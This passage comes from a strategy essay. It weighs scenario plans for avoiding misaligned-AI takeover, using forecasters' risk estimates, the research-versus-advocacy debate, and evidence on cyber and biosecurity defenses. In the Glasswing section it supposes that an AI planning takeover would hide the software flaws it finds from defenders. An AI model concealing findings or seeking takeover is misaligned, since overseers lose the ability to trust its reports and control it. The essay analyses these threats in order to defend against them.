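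The two sets of plans don't match exactly. In *AI 2040*, Plan B involves sabotaging China's AI program. A separate Plan C+, in which domestic regulation buys time, has odds of 8 to 25 percent. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety. If safety gets less than 1 percent, it becomes Plan E.

Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go to improving what happens under Plans C and D, and emphasized the people who lead and work at AI companies. We can see why by multiplying each plan's odds by its risk. In 2026, he gave Plan D a 28 percent chance of happening and, if it did, a 45 percent chance of ending in takeover. A project that removed a tenth of that risk would lower the overall risk of takeover by about 1.3 percentage points. He put the risk under Plan C at about 20 percent, so removing a tenth of it would lower the overall risk by 0.2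 to 0.4 points at the odds in the table. For Plan A, using his original risk estimate of 7 percent, the reduction would be at most 0.1 points.

By 2026, the five estimated a 19 to 30 percent risk of takeover under Plan A, so Greenblatt must have raised his estimate from 7 percent to at least 19. That brings Plan A close to Plan C in this calculation, but leaves both far behind Plan D. The calculation also assumes that removing a tenth of the risk is equally easy under any plan. Doing so may be easier under Plan C than under Plan D, because the company's leaders would be willing to use the results.

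All five forecasters rated Plan D the most likely, so a planner who looked only at the most likely case would also have worked on it. We therefore can't judge from Greenblatt's choice which rule is better. Plan E is more informative because it has the highest risk, but technical researchers would have almost nobody to work with. Greenblatt thought people facing Plan E should focus on increasing political will. As with a fast takeover, a given kind of work doesn't necessarily do the most good in the most dangerous case.

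Under Plan D, safety methods must require few resources. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimate that safety researchers would do about 200 person-years of work under Plan D, compared with a million under Plan A. *Ten people on the inside* recommends working now on techniques that a company could use on a low budget. This is partly why Redwood Research works on AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. The essay also suggests that if the leading company is irresponsible, more careful companies behind it should do research that the leader can adopt.

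Plan C has a better-placed safety team but is far from safe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would pause once its AIs could do AI research and safety work themselves, then use most of its lead to make them trustworthy before letting them manage the rest of AI development. The summary calls misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome", though Larsen puts the risk at about 70 percent and Greenblatt at about 20 percent.

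This disagreement affects what planners should try to change. On Greenblatt's 2026 figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk of takeover by 0.25 points, and moving it from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by at most 0.26. Persuading one company to spend its lead on safety would then be almost as valuable as getting a treaty, and probably much easier. But Lifland estimates the risk of takeover at 75 percent for Plan D, 60 percent for Plan C and 28 percent for Plan A. On his figures, moving a point from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk by 0.15 points, and moving it to Plan A lowers the risk by 0.47, about three times as much. Lifland says he isn't at all confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

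### The reply that political will is the bottleneck

In 2026, some people who lobby governments about AI argued that this approach treats political will as fixed, when it is the main thing to change. They said companies and governments weren't using safety measures that researchers already understood, so new ones would probably go unused too. They wanted far more people meeting ministers, officials and journalists, even if that meant fewer writing research papers.

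By Greenblatt's figures, removing a tenth of the risk under Plan D would lower overall risk by about 1.3 percentage points. Advocates would have to shift about 5 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to achieve the same reduction. That is a large shift, since none of the five forecasters gave Plan A more than a 15 percent chance. But removing a tenth of the risk from a company racing at nearly full speed would also be hard for researchers, especially if the company ignores them, and neither side has shown that its task is easier.

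Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the political problem was harder than the plan suggests. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and as inseparable from relations with China. The commenter thought politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and find the idea of superintelligence absurd. If the commenter is right, advocates have to explain the basics to politicians before any treaty is possible. But that is also a reason to doubt that advocates can change the odds quickly.

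Advocacy can backfire as well. If campaigners alarm politicians without giving them a workable proposal, the politicians may adopt bad rules that are hard to repeal, or decide that their own country has to build superintelligence first. A failed research project, by contrast, usually wastes only the money and time spent on it.

Some research also builds political will, which makes the choice less stark. The roadmap for Plan C includes using AI to demonstrate the dangers and to improve the technology for verifying that other countries are keeping an agreement. Demonstrations could make governments more willing to accept a slowdown, and better verification could make one easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project's advice to policymakers includes tracking chips and funding verification research, according to Hamamoto. Even an advocate who thinks political will matters most has a reason to fund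 this work, because a government that wants an agreement will need some way to enforce it.

### How well existing defenses work

The scores for pathogen detection and shutdown capacity are guesses, and research on real defenses doesn't yet provide better numbers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that efforts to make society more resilient to AI were largely untested, with some measures mature and others barely begun. They added that governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence.

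*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, and says there are gaps in how governments and companies have put incident response into practice. It recommends both controlling the supplies an attacker would need and preparing for the aftermath of an attack.

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks, because they happen every day. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used automated tools designed for testing an organization's own security. The tools look for systems that anyone can reach from the internet, then try long lists of weak passwords. The flaws they exploited were old, many of them the result of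 years of postponed maintenance, but attackers could now find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

The attacks were also cheap and persistent. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers combined these tools with inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to other models. Some organizations lost services, and others were breached.

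CyberScoop reported that the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* says that in the agency's annual review, published earlier that month, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a phishing message, the misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. An organization that secures all four has dealt with most of the problem, at least for now. In June, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) similarly said that effective security controls remain the best line of defense against flaws discovered by AI.

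This is encouraging evidence for civilian defense in contestable attempts, because an AI of modest ability would probably try the easiest routes first, and organizations already know how to close many of them. It is much weaker evidence about fast takeovers. The agency was describing people with common tools, who didn't need to look for unknown flaws while easy ones were available. Closing the easy routes might stop them, but more capable attackers might turn to harder ones.

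The British evidence also shows how slowly people adopt defenses that work. Default passwords and exposed systems are decades-old problems, and energy companies still run old equipment that wasn't designed to connect to the internet. In Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne says that organizations have tolerated such weaknesses for far too long. A funder who wants to protect a power grid may therefore achieve more by paying for repairs than by funding the invention of a new defense.

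Some of this work is under way. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the number of British organizations certified for basic security rose by almost 20 percent in a year, and enrollment in a free warning service rose by 52 percent. The agency is also building a national system of automated defenses over five years. A pilot that used advanced AI to search government code found hundreds of potential flaws. These figures measure how much defenders are doing, but not how many attacks failed as a result.

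Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave selected organizations access to find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, an Epoch AI review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

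The project's head start lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months may be enough to repair a widely used program whose maintainers respond quickly, but not the control systems of thousands of electric utilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats the work that followed Mythos as preparation for more capable attackers in the coming months and years.

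Glasswing is a working example of using a lead for defense. It depends on the leading AI reporting the flaws it finds, and an AI planning a takeover would have a reason to hide them. Defenders can reduce this danger by having models from several developers check the same code. Repaired flaws stay repaired, even if the AI that found them later turns against the defenders.

### Benefits apart from takeover

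Planners find it easier to agree on measures that also help against human attackers or natural pandemics. To justify a measure that is useful only in an AI takeover attempt, they have to agree on how likely an attempt is and whether people could resist it. If a minister thinks the chance of any attempt is 1 percent rather than 85 percent, the value of every measure in the table against a takeover attempt falls by a factor of 85. But better virus tests would still help in the next influenza pandemic, and secure passwords would still help stop criminals.

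Suppose a detection network costs $1 billion a year. If it saves $1.5 billion a year in ordinary epidemics, it is worth buying even for someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible. If it saves only $600 million, that skeptic should not pay the full cost but could reasonably pay $600 million of it. Someone worried about takeover would then have to pay the other $400 million, or 40 percent of the cost, so each dollar from the takeover budget would buy 2.5 times as much detection. The network's value per unit of takeover money would rise from 1.0 to 2.5 points, above the halt's 2.3.

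This works only if the health ministry's money depends on the takeover funder's contribution. If the ministry would have built the whole network anyway, the takeover funder has added nothing. If the ministry would have built most of it, the funder should pay for features the ministry wouldn't choose, such as sensors that detect unknown viruses. Natural epidemics usually attract attention by making people ill, but an attacker might design a disease to spread unnoticed. The cheapest system for ordinary outbreaks could therefore miss the attack the takeover funder fears most.

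Shared measures also give planners more chances to learn. Hospitals test their defenses every flu season, and utilities find out whether backup equipment works whenever a storm cuts the power. Planners can use these events to replace some of the guesswork in the table with measurements, although a storm doesn't adapt the way an AI would.

Human attackers make the case more urgent. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some defenses against those novices would also help against an AI using the same weapons, so a government can begin building them without deciding whether AI systems will ever seek power.

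The other two measures are harder to agree on. Shutdown capacity has some everyday uses, such as isolating a hacked network, but many people would worry about who controls it. A halt would delay useful medicines and products along with dangerous systems, so someone who doubts the danger sees mostly drawbacks. Supporters of a halt have to win the argument about AI takeover first, which supporters of better virus tests don't need to do.

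Even popular measures can move slowly. Biosecurity experts have long recommended that companies check orders for synthetic DNA, and the US government's AI Action Plan supported the idea, but by July 2026 the checks still weren't compulsory. Easy agreement can also mislead a planner about priorities, because if everyone funds the measures that nobody opposes, virus tests and password rules may reach diminishing returns while work on a halt or on shutdown capacity remains short of money. A planner with a small, flexible budget might do more good by leaving the popular measures to ministries and paying for something that only people worried about takeover would fund.
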